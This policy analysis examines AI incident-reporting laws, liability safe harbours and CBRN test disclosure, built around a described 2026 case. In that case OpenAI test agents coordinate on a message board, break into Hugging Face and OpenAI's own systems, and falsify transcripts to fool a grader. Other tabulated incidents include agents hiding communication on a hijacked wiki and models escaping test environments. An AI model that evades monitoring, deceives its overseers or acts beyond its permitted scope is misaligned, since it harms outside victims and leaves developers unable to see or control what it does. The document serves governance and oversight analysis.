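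METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. It also corrected OpenAI's first explanation by finding that the agents seemed less interested in stealing answers than in learning how the test was scored. Many believed an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify those transcripts. They succeeded on a small scale in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. OpenAI's July 21 disclosure included none of this.

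The investigation was independent but narrow. It covered only June 26 to July 13, which excluded the warning signs in May and the period when the agents later broke into OpenAI's own systems. Mission Local reported that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated the incident or fixed its causes. As a result, no outsider has published an assessment of the decision to resume testing. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments.

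METR acknowledges that its staff, while drafting, considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgment calls. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no sign that they softened any, but any investigator who depends on invitations will face this pressure. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR wants, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved. With a legal right to that access, investigators would not need an invitation.

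### Applying the state definition

SB 53 was the only state reporting law in force in July. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident are easy to rule out, because the breach didn't kill or injure anyone and the financial damage appears to have been limited. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense, but SB 53 counts a loss of control only if someone gets hurt. The fourth kind is dangerous deception of the developer, and lawyers disagree about each part of that definition.

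The duty to report applies only if the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable. The agents had broken the rules, but perhaps they had just used every means available, and nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide it. METR's findings a month later made the case for deception much stronger. OpenAI could still reply that the agents were trying to fool a grader, not their supervisors, but that distinction is hard to maintain when the developer relies on the same transcripts to see what its agents have done.

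SB 53 also excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED took this exclusion to cover the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, because the test measured hacking skill and its designers had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better. Under KQED's reading, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything that went wrong in a laboratory by pointing out that a test was under way.

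The hardest requirement to satisfy is that the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a court could reasonably decide either way. Arnold and Llerena consider the breach far from the mass injury or billion-dollar damage that the law describes. They add that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, so greater hacking skill alone is weak evidence of such an increase. But the breach was a cyberattack that a model carried out without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the routes to catastrophe listed in the law, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot".

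California officials decided that OpenAI owed no report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR published its evidence of falsified transcripts 16 days later. The office does not seem to have changed its position, since a spokesperson told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to cover every cyber incident at an AI company.

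The definition is awkward to apply before a report is due. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, any report to California was due by August 4. By then METR's researchers had made only the first of their three visits. OpenAI would have had to decide whether its agents had been deceptive while it was still finding out what they had done.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the same breach in 2027 would raise the same doubts there, with only 72 hours to resolve them. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the breach would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI's leaders also opposed SB 1047, but they have since called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

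Older laws do not clearly fill the gap. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal information, and that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of finding it material to investors. These rules protect people whose data has leaked and shareholders of the affected company. In a case like this one, Hugging Face would probably have the duty to notify people, because it held the data.

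### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). That claim does not depend on whether the company owed the state an incident report.

The suit could still reveal more than a report would have. A court can order a company to hand over internal records, which might show who saw the warning in late May and what they did about it. Mission Local reported that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI with little success. But litigation takes years and a settlement could leave the records private, so a suit is a poor way for officials to learn about a danger in time to act.

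### Applying the EU definition

Lawyers also disagree about whether EU law required OpenAI to report the breach, although OpenAI did notify the AI Office. One dispute is over whether the harm qualifies. Fischer and Presta note that the breach led to no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property, so it arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

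There is a reasonable case, though, that the breach was serious enough to report. The agents obtained some private data, and Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials. If any of the data was personal, the breach might have infringed EU data-protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. Whether this was serious enough depends on terms that the Act leaves vague. OpenAI had also signed the code of practice, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Counting from July 20, its report was due on July 25.

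The other dispute is whether the Act applied at all. Küsters, of the think tank cep, argues that it probably did not, because the model was unreleased and the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". MLex adds that the exemption does not cover real-world testing, but it is unclear how this applies to a model that reaches the real world by itself.

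Küsters's argument also applies to only some of the agents. Most of the activity came from the research model, but agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol took part too and copied private data into a public dataset. OpenAI described only the research model as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market by July, the exemption would not have excused OpenAI from reporting what that model did.

Bastians and Herbosch concluded in October that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This seems right for a company that had signed the Code, in a case that involved more than one model. A company that had not signed would have a much better argument for not reporting an incident that involved a single unreleased model.

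OpenAI's notice did not satisfy the AI Office. In later requests for information, the office asked companies, among other things, whether they run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). MLex reported in September that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide.

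The same event led to a notice and a series of official questions in Brussels, while officials in California decided that no report was due. This may be partly because reporting in the EU carries little legal risk for a company. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, act legal notes, so a company in doubt can file one and leave the legal argument for later. OpenAI also faced a regulator that was about to gain the power to fine it. But the notice is weak evidence that the EU's duty brings incidents to light, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and OpenAI had publicly admitted its part or was about to.

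### Applying the two federal bills

Moran's bill would have required a report if the Secretary of Commerce had chosen to cover OpenAI's models. The agents evaded safeguards and gained access without authorization. They also showed that they could seriously help attacks on important software, a capability the bill lists separately. OpenAI might have argued that the behavior was excluded because a hacking test had elicited it. That exclusion would not apply to the capability, and it would be hard to justify even for the evasion, since nobody had designed the test to make agents attack another company. The report would have been due on July 27, seven days after July 20.

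If the internal team's observations in late May counted as the company's knowledge, OpenAI would have had to report in the first week of June, about five weeks before the attack. The officials who received the report might well have done nothing. The greater benefit would probably have come inside OpenAI, because someone with authority would have had to read the team's findings and sign a report about them. But a team that did not see the significance of the messages might not have thought them reportable.

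The original FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report too, by July 23, because it covers loss of control even when nobody gets hurt. The bill does not define that term, so the requirement would depend on how it was interpreted. Hundreds of agents attacked another company for several days without OpenAI's knowledge, which most people would call a loss of control. OpenAI could answer that it was able to stop the tests once it noticed. Its account seems to leave room for this argument, since it describes models nearing abilities that "could allow for real loss of control". The bill's other categories would have provided little further basis for requiring a report. OpenAI does not describe any unauthorized access to model weights, and the bill's deception category is much the same as California's.

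### The other incidents of 2026

The table lists other incidents that became public during the year. The state AI laws and the EU AI Act require companies to report incidents to officials, not to the public, so the last column covers only reports to officials.

| Incident | When it happened | When it was disclosed | Who revealed it | Did an AI law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over a dormant German wiki | Spring, for two months | Early September | Outside researchers; OpenAI confirmed it on September 5 | Not in California; unclear in the EU, where OpenAI filed a report |
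| An OpenAI model escapes a test environment and posts to GitHub | By July 20 | July 20 | OpenAI | No clear duty |
| An OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | September | OpenAI, in an email to the Australian government | No clear duty |
| Anthropic models break into outside systems during tests (four incidents) | The first by July 30, the last by September 9 | July 30 to September 9 | Anthropic | Not in California; unclear in the EU |
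| An Anthropic model under test submits visa applications to the US State Department | By October 9 | By October 9 | Anthropic | No clear duty |
| A Meta model breaks into another company during a test | By August | August | Meta | Not in California; unclear in the EU |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies during an outside lab's test | About July | September | Google, after a newspaper asked | No clear duty |

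The Medicare dates come from Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and the Anthropic dates come from the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). CNN reported the Meta case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported the Google case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover the German wiki or the Anthropic and Meta incidents known by early September. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition.

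These incidents give some support to the case for voluntary reporting, because developers revealed most of them themselves even though no law clearly required it. Anthropic published a detailed account of its failures, and OpenAI let outsiders publish findings that embarrassed it.

But the companies also decided when to disclose incidents. OpenAI waited a month to report the Medicare breach and then sent the news to a general public inbox, as Fischer and Presta report. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public about Gemini, until The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), Fortune counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by October 16, most of them from May or June. If a wider law had covered these events, a deadline of three, seven or even fifteen days after discovery would have brought many of them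 to officials sooner. There is therefore better evidence that companies report late than that they conceal incidents altogether, though evidence of concealment is inherently hard to find.

The German wiki case shows a different weakness. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents used the abandoned site to pass messages to each other in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the activity, although Reuters established that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before saying anything publicly. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company met the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay". It is also unclear which deadline in the Code applied, because nothing was stolen and nobody has shown any measurable harm.

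A reporting duty cannot make a company disclose an incident it has not noticed. OpenAI says its system for monitoring its models' reasoning was not running on the July tests. Its later analysis found that the current version of the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. GovAI's brief recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. These would have helped Hugging Face, which knew for days that an AI had broken in but not whose it was. Rules on monitoring and attribution may do as much to uncover incidents as a wider definition of what companies must report.

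### What the record can show

This record contains only incidents that became public. In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers did not mean that nothing similar had happened to them. Within about two months, Meta and Google had confirmed break-ins of their own. Other incidents may remain undisclosed, but the known cases give no basis for estimating how many.

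Comparisons between companies are equally risky. OpenAI accounts for more of the known incidents than any other company. Its safeguards might have been worse, or it might have run more tests with them off, searched its records harder after July, or attracted more attention from researchers and journalists. A company that kept poor logs and published nothing would look safer than it was.

Most of the reports that governments have received are not public. California does not have to publish a count until 2027, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In the EU, The Next Web called the wiki report the first serious-incident filing since the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August. OpenAI had told the office about Hugging Face as well. These facts do not show how many reports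 have been filed, and officials may hold reports of incidents that the public has never heard of. If so, the laws are working better than they appear to be.

The laws are also too new to test fairly whether they change behavior. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the AI Office could not fine anyone until August 2, after the Hugging Face breach and the occupation of the German wiki. A company that disclosed an incident in September may have done so because of the law, because a victim or a reporter already knew, or because OpenAI's experience in July had shown that late disclosure can look bad. The best evidence of an effect would be a prompt report of an incident with no victim and no outside witness, but such a report is the least likely to become public because of confidentiality.

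The evidence from 2026 does show, more narrowly, that the state definition is very restrictive. Officials in the one state where it applied decided that it did not cover hundreds of agents attacking another company. This finding does not depend on how many incidents remain hidden, and it would hold even if every developer had complied perfectly.

The record contains almost no evidence about CBRN risk. All of these incidents involved agents that strayed into other people's systems or websites, where they left traces that a victim or a researcher could find. None involved a user who got a model's help with a weapon, or a developer that discovered its model could give such help. A company could have had several such cases in 2026 without any trace appearing on anyone else's servers.

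## Why safe harbours leave the duty to report in force

California sued OpenAI less than four months after the company admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. Other developers will presumably want some protection from lawsuits before they tell officials about their own failures. Legislators and scholars have proposed liability safe harbours, which would shield a developer that takes certain precautions. The three proposals below require very different precautions, and none expressly preserves a duty to report incidents. But none would clearly cancel that duty either, mostly because the drafters were writing about claims for damages, and a fine for not reporting is a separate kind of liability.

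### Three liability shields

The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposed a voluntary certificate for developers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety and security standards. A developer that met one body's standards and passed its yearly audit would be immune from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over other people's misuse of its models. For example, if a customer used a certified developer's model to plan a poisoning, the victims could sue the poisoner but not the developer.

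A developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdrew its certificate. The commission could also revoke the private body's license, which would strip protection from every developer that body had certified. Ball hopes this would discourage companies from seeking out the most lenient body.

The certificate would not cover harm from a company's own use of its models. Ball's example is a model that escapes from its secure environment and harms outsiders. Something close to this happened to Hugging Face the following year. He would also keep statutory liability in place, so a certified developer could still owe a state penalty for failing to report an incident.

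Ball's scheme has no reporting duty of its own. He mentions incidents only to say that lawmakers could one day judge the private bodies by how many injuries and how much property damage their developers' models had caused. Somebody would have to report those incidents before anyone could count them. A private body could make reporting a condition of its certificate, but it would not have to.

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, is a much narrower proposal from Senator Cynthia Lummis. It would shield a developer from liability for errors its product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a description of the product's training data, tests and limitations, along with the instructions that shape its behavior. It would also have to tell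 professionals about the known ways the product fails. Recklessness and willful misconduct would void the immunity. The bill would have little effect on CBRN cases, because someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon is not a professional serving a client.

The RISE Act requires a developer that discovers a new and material kind of failure to update its public documents within 30 days. Suppose a developer learns on March 1 that its product miscalculates children's doses, and it has published nothing by March 31. If a doctor who would have heeded a warning harms a child on April 10, the developer has no immunity for that injury. It would keep its immunity for an injury on March 20, because the 30 days had not yet passed. The Act would not require the developer to report either injury to an official.

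The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill known as SB 3444, would give developers the broadest protection from liability for catastrophes. It covers "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a CBRN weapon, or from a model that acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime for a person. A developer would not be liable if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a report on the model. The bill protects developers only from claims over the largest disasters. It could stop families from suing over a nerve gas attack that killed 100 people, but not over one that killed 90 and hurt nobody else.

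OpenAI backed SB 3444, Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have created an incident reporting system. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. As of April, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) was a February 18 referral to a panel on AI and social media. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires incident reports.

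SB 3444 itself does not require incident reporting. A developer's protocol must describe how the company would monitor for critical harm and respond to it, but the response need not include telling the state. A developer could take on a reporting duty indirectly, because it could qualify for the shield by agreeing to be bound by the EU's code of practice, whose signatories promise to report serious incidents to the AI Office. But the bill requires only that the developer agree, and does not clearly make the shield depend on keeping the promise.

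| | Ball's certificate | RISE Act | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shields the developer from | Tort claims over misuse by others | Civil claims over errors in professional work | Liability for the largest disasters |
| Main conditions | Meet a private body's standards; pass a yearly audit | Publish and update documents about the product | Publish a protocol and a report on the model; follow the protocol before release |
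| Conduct that voids the shield | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence | Recklessness or willful misconduct | Causing the harm intentionally or recklessly |
| Reports of incidents to officials | Not required | Not required | Not required, except indirectly through the EU code |
| State fines for not reporting | Left in place, as statutory liability | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The RISE Act grants immunity for "errors" and SB 3444 for "critical harms". A late report is neither, so a developer would have only a weak argument that the bills also excuse it from fines for breaking reporting rules.

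### A federal rule in place of California's

Under California's SB 53, a developer that uses substituted compliance must still report, but under a federal rule that is about as demanding as the state's or more so. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the federal rule must also aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. The Office of Emergency Services may decline to approve a rule that qualifies, and it must withdraw its approval if the rule stops qualifying.

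A developer that opts for a stricter federal rule can violate California law in cases where it otherwise would not have. If the office had approved a federal rule with a 72-hour deadline, a developer that chose it and discovered an incident on June 1 would have to report by June 4. A report on June 9 would meet California's own deadline of June 16, but under SB 53, missing the federal deadline would still violate state law.

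Federal guidance can qualify too, even if it is voluntary, but a developer that chose it would break state law by not following it. The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 would probably not qualify, because they leave out attacks in which a person directs the model, and California requires developers to report the worst of those. Moran's bill has a shorter deadline than SB 53 and a longer list of events, but the office would still have to check that the bill covered the same developers and was as strict about emergencies.

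### Why a shield should not cover silence

One reason a liability shield should not remove the duty to report is that officials need reports to know whether a developer qualifies for the shield. Under SB 3444, a court would have to decide whether the developer followed its protocol and whether it was reckless. The evidence would be in the developer's own records, and nobody outside would ask for them without knowing of the incident. Ball's yearly audits would help, but an auditor who visits every January might not hear of a February incident for eleven months.

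A certificate also goes out of date. It describes the precautions a company took before the audit, while an incident may be evidence that those precautions do not work. Ball's private bodies could withdraw a certificate because of such evidence, but only if someone gave it to them. The RISE Act addresses a similar problem by requiring developers to update their documents. By contrast, SB 3444 does not require a developer to publish a new protocol or report if it does not reasonably foresee any material difference between a new model and one it has already evaluated. An incident involving the new model might be the first sign that the developer was wrong.

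This reasoning has limits, since many incidents are poor evidence against a certificate. A thief guessing an employee's password gives little reason to doubt the company's tests for biological weapons risk. But the company should not decide alone which incidents matter.

The ease of reporting is also a good argument for an unconditional duty, but only when the law limits how others may use the report. California's short form is trivial to fill in, but a single admission in it could help a plaintiff win a very large case.

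The main danger of a safe harbour that also protected companies that failed to report is that it would reward concealment. Even without one, companies can have a financial reason not to report. In a hypothetical case, a lawsuit over an incident would cost a company $50 million. If the company says nothing, there is a 10% chance that outsiders find out and sue, so silence costs it $5 million on average. If it reports, the chance of a lawsuit rises to 30% and the average cost to $15 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million adds only $100,000 to the average cost of silence, because the company would pay it only if the state found out, so a company that cared only about money would still not report.

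Keeping the duty in force is therefore not enough to make companies report. Legislators could raise the fine, make reporting less risky, or make the shield conditional on reporting. A company that could lose a $50 million shield would have a much better reason to report, but none of the three proposals makes the shield conditional.

### The case for protecting those who report

Critics of a duty to report without legal protection argue that fear of lawsuits makes reports late and guarded. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four reasons a developer might hesitate to report: legal liability, the loss of trade secrets, damage to its reputation and the worry that competitors would stay silent. It proposes a safe harbour from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework", modelled on environmental and financial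 regulation, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from such protection.

The wording of these safe harbours could be read as protecting a company only from lawsuits over the act of reporting, such as a claim that it had revealed a business partner's secrets. It could also be read as keeping the report out of a lawsuit over the harm itself. Companies presumably worry much more about liability for the harm, so the narrower protection alone might not make them more candid.

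GovAI recommends a pilot of safe harbour arrangements to encourage candid, early reporting. In the same brief, it asks governments to widen the mandatory duty to include near misses, so it treats legal protection as an incentive to report well, not a substitute for reporting. A pilot is sensible because there is little evidence of how much such protection would change AI companies' behavior. There are so few frontier developers that officials could not learn much from comparing the number of reports before and after the pilot starts. They might learn more by checking whether protected reports mention missed warnings. OpenAI left the warning signs its staff had seen in May out of its first account of the Hugging Face breach, though nobody has shown that it did so for fear of lawsuits.

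Some members of Congress want to increase developers' liability, which would strengthen the case for protecting reports. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). If either passed, an honest report could expose a company to far more liability than it does now.

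### How Moran's bill would protect reports

Moran's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require companies to report and give their reports strong legal protection. In a civil, criminal or administrative case, nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, nor could anyone demand a copy in a lawsuit. The same would apply to anything the company created solely to prepare the report. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it. Journalists could not get the report through public-records laws, and the company would keep its trade secret protection and attorney-client privilege.

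The bill, unlike the liability shields, states outright that this protection does not excuse a failure to report. Officials could use a report to prevent harm to the public or to national security, or to enforce the reporting duty, for example if a report filed on May 20 gave April 2 as the date of discovery. The company would remain liable for the incident itself if someone could prove the case with information "obtained independently of the report". Server logs, for example, exist whether or not a company files a report, so victims could still demand them.

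California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably have gone ahead under these rules, because Hugging Face, METR and OpenAI had already published many of the facts.

Whether evidence counts as independent is less clear when officials find it by following up on a report. Suppose a federal prosecutor reads a report, learns which server the agents used and subpoenas its logs. The logs were not part of the report, but she would not have known to ask for them without it. Letting her use them would give companies a reason to leave useful details out of their reports, while excluding them would let a company protect itself from damaging evidence by reporting it early. Congress could settle this in a sentence, preferably before the first case arises.

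The bill does at least change the calculation in the earlier example. A report that nobody can use in court should not make a lawsuit much more likely, so reporting would still cost about $5 million on average. The maximum penalty for not reporting is $2 million a day. If outsiders discovered the incident 100 days after the deadline, the company could owe $200 million on top of the $50 million lawsuit, and a 10% chance of that costs an average of $25 million. The Secretary of Commerce could set a much lower penalty, but a company could not count on it.

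### Lessons from pilots and hacked companies

American aviation and cybersecurity law both protect those who report, and both leave some duties outside the protection.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, a pilot describes cutting across a corner of controlled airspace after another radio call drowned out part of an instruction. The pilot thought the controller had given permission to enter, but the instruction was to stay out. Nobody was hurt, and the pilot reported the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

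Under the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46, a pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a license suspension, though the FAA may still find that the pilot broke the rules. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have had another in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes do not qualify. Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations also bars the FAA from using these reports in enforcement actions, except when they concern accidents or crimes. Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents immediately, and a report to NASA does not remove that duty.

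AI developers would gain less from such a waiver than pilots do, because the state AI laws do not fine developers for having an incident. Developers probably fear private lawsuits most, and the FAA's waiver does not prevent those. Some proposals adopt aviation's reporting without its protection. According to TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, more than 120 organizations back SAFE, a scheme for incidents involving AI agents that calls for detailed evidence but offers no immunity to those who report.

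The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is a closer precedent because it makes reporting compulsory. It is separate from the 2015 information-sharing law that is about to expire. CIRCIA requires companies in critical industries to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and to report a ransom payment within 24 hours. Litigants cannot use the report as evidence, and governments generally cannot use information obtained solely from the report to regulate or penalize the company.

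If CISA suspects that a company has not reported an incident, it can ask the company for information and issue a subpoena if it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours. If the company defies the subpoena, CISA can refer the matter to the US attorney general, who can take the company to court. If the answers to a subpoena suggest grounds for prosecution or regulatory action, CISA may pass them to officials who can act on them. The same facts can therefore be much more dangerous to a company if it waits for officials to demand them, which gives it a good reason to report even without a large fine.

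### One attack, three choices

The table shows how one hypothetical case would turn out under each design. A customer follows a model's expert advice, makes a toxic gas and seriously injures 120 people. The developer, which had met the conditions of every scheme and was not reckless, finds the customer's conversations with the model on March 1. It could report on March 4, within every deadline below, report late on April 1, or never report. If it never reports, officials learn of the conversations from a victim's lawyer on June 16. The table assumes that each scheme is law, that a state reporting duty applies alongside the liability shields, and that Moran's bill covers the event.

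| | Reports on March 4 | Reports on April 1 | Never reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's certificate | Victims cannot sue the developer | Shield probably holds; state fine possible | Shield lost if the silence amounts to deceit; state fine possible |
| SB 3444 | Victims cannot sue the developer | Shield holds; state fine possible | Shield holds; state fine possible |
| SB 53 with no liability shield | No penalty; victims can sue | Fine of up to $1 million; victims can sue | Fine of up to $1 million; victims can sue |
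| Moran's bill | No penalty; victims can sue, but not with the report | Penalty of up to $48 million; report apparently still protected | Penalty of up to $200 million by June 16; no report to protect |
| CIRCIA's design, if Congress extended it to AI | Report protected; victims can sue on other evidence | Protection less certain | Subpoena; prosecutors and regulators may use the answers |

The RISE Act would not help the developer, because the customer was not a professional serving a client. An aviation-style waiver would not help either, because it excludes crimes.

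SB 53 gives a company little reason to report an incident once it has missed the deadline, because the maximum fine is the same for a report that is a day late as for one that never arrives. The daily penalty in Moran's bill gives the company a reason to report even after a long delay, and late reports appear to keep their protection under that bill.

SB 3444 has the worst result, because the developer would keep its shield after hiding an attack that injured 120 people. The bill's conditions concern only what the developer did before and at the model's release. Removing the whole shield for any late report might be too harsh, since a clerical error could expose a company to a billion-dollar claim. Under the RISE Act, a developer that fails to update its documents loses immunity only for harm that the failure causes. Illinois could apply this milder rule to incident reports. If the developer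 hid the gas attack and another customer used the same method in May, the developer would keep its shield for the first attack. It would lose the shield for the second if a timely report would have prevented that attack.

### Should there be any safe harbour?

Some groups oppose any liability shield. In July 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that complying with a federal system should not create "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability". The group also argued that all three leading developers had retreated from their safety promises, or found ways around them, over the previous two years. If that is right, a shield that depends on a protocol the developer wrote for itself, as in SB 3444, would be far too easy to earn.

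The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harm, without a blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for a federal framework's other duties. A company that can get immunity by filing paperwork has less reason to take those duties seriously. *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills*, from the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, asks legislators to reject the RISE Act because it would block state laws. In her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Senator Cynthia Lummis denies that the RISE Act, her bill, creates "blanket immunity".

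Ball replies that lawsuits are a poor way to govern AI development. Most cases settle or end in dismissal, so courts set few precedents, and only about half of the compensation awarded reaches victims. Judges and juries without technical knowledge would write the first safety standards. He also compares AI to electricity, since nobody sues a power company when a customer misuses its power. The comparison is weak for CBRN weapons because an AI developer can often detect and refuse a request for help with a nerve agent, whereas a power company cannot tell how its customers use electricity. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only developers could take primary responsibility.

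Opponents of liability shields can still support protecting reports from use as evidence. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation favored incentives for companies to voluntarily report serious risks, including CBRN risks. Moran's bill would give companies such an incentive without giving them immunity for the harm they cause. Victims could not use the report as evidence, but without the protection, the company might never have written it.

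## How disclosure of CBRN self-evaluations has been proposed and adopted

Before any harm occurs, a developer can learn from its own tests that a model could help someone make a weapon. In October 2023, the White House issued Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report the results of their own tests for biological weapons risk until official testing guidance was ready. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later.

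### The interim clause of 2023

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing very powerful models or intended to. Each company had to report how its models performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The tests were supposed to follow guidance from NIST, but NIST had 270 days to write it, so companies would have to start reporting about six months before the guidance was due.

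Until NIST's guidance existed, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects: biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication.

This was narrower than a duty to disclose all CBRN self-evaluations, since it left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also covered only tests that a company had run, so a company that had never tested its model's knowledge of pathogens had nothing to report. A company that had run such a test had to report the result, whether or not it was alarming. Officials could therefore have seen which tests each company used and which ones found nothing.

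The order also set interim thresholds for which models it covered. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, these were 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes. The state laws kept only the 10^26 threshold, so they could miss a specialized model that designs viruses, even if it were far more relevant to biological weapons than a large chatbot.

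### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a standing reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would notify the bureau every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. The bureau would then send them questions, including some about red-team results, and they would have 30 days to answer.

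The bureau's proposal no longer treated this reporting as interim, so companies would have kept reporting the results of their own tests every quarter, whether or not NIST finished its guidance. The proposed text required results from "relevant AI red-team testing" without mentioning that guidance, and its explanation repeated the four subjects from the order's interim provision.

The results would have stayed confidential under the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law the rule relied on, unless the president decided that secrecy was contrary to the national defense. That law lets the government study whether American industry can meet defense needs, so the bureau had to present questions about biological weapons, awkwardly, as a way of preparing the defense industry. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about two months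 of one person's work at each company if there were 15.

The rule was still a proposal in November 2024 (AGORA, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). Trump revoked the underlying order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The government was still working on guidance for biological testing in the fall of 2024, when a national security memorandum gave the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, another 180 days to tell developers how to measure such capabilities (Center for Health Security, 2024). Under the 2023 order, the gap before this guidance was meant to last six months, but the guidance was still unfinished a year later.

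### What developers must disclose now

The duties in force today come from the states and the European Union, and none of them is temporary.

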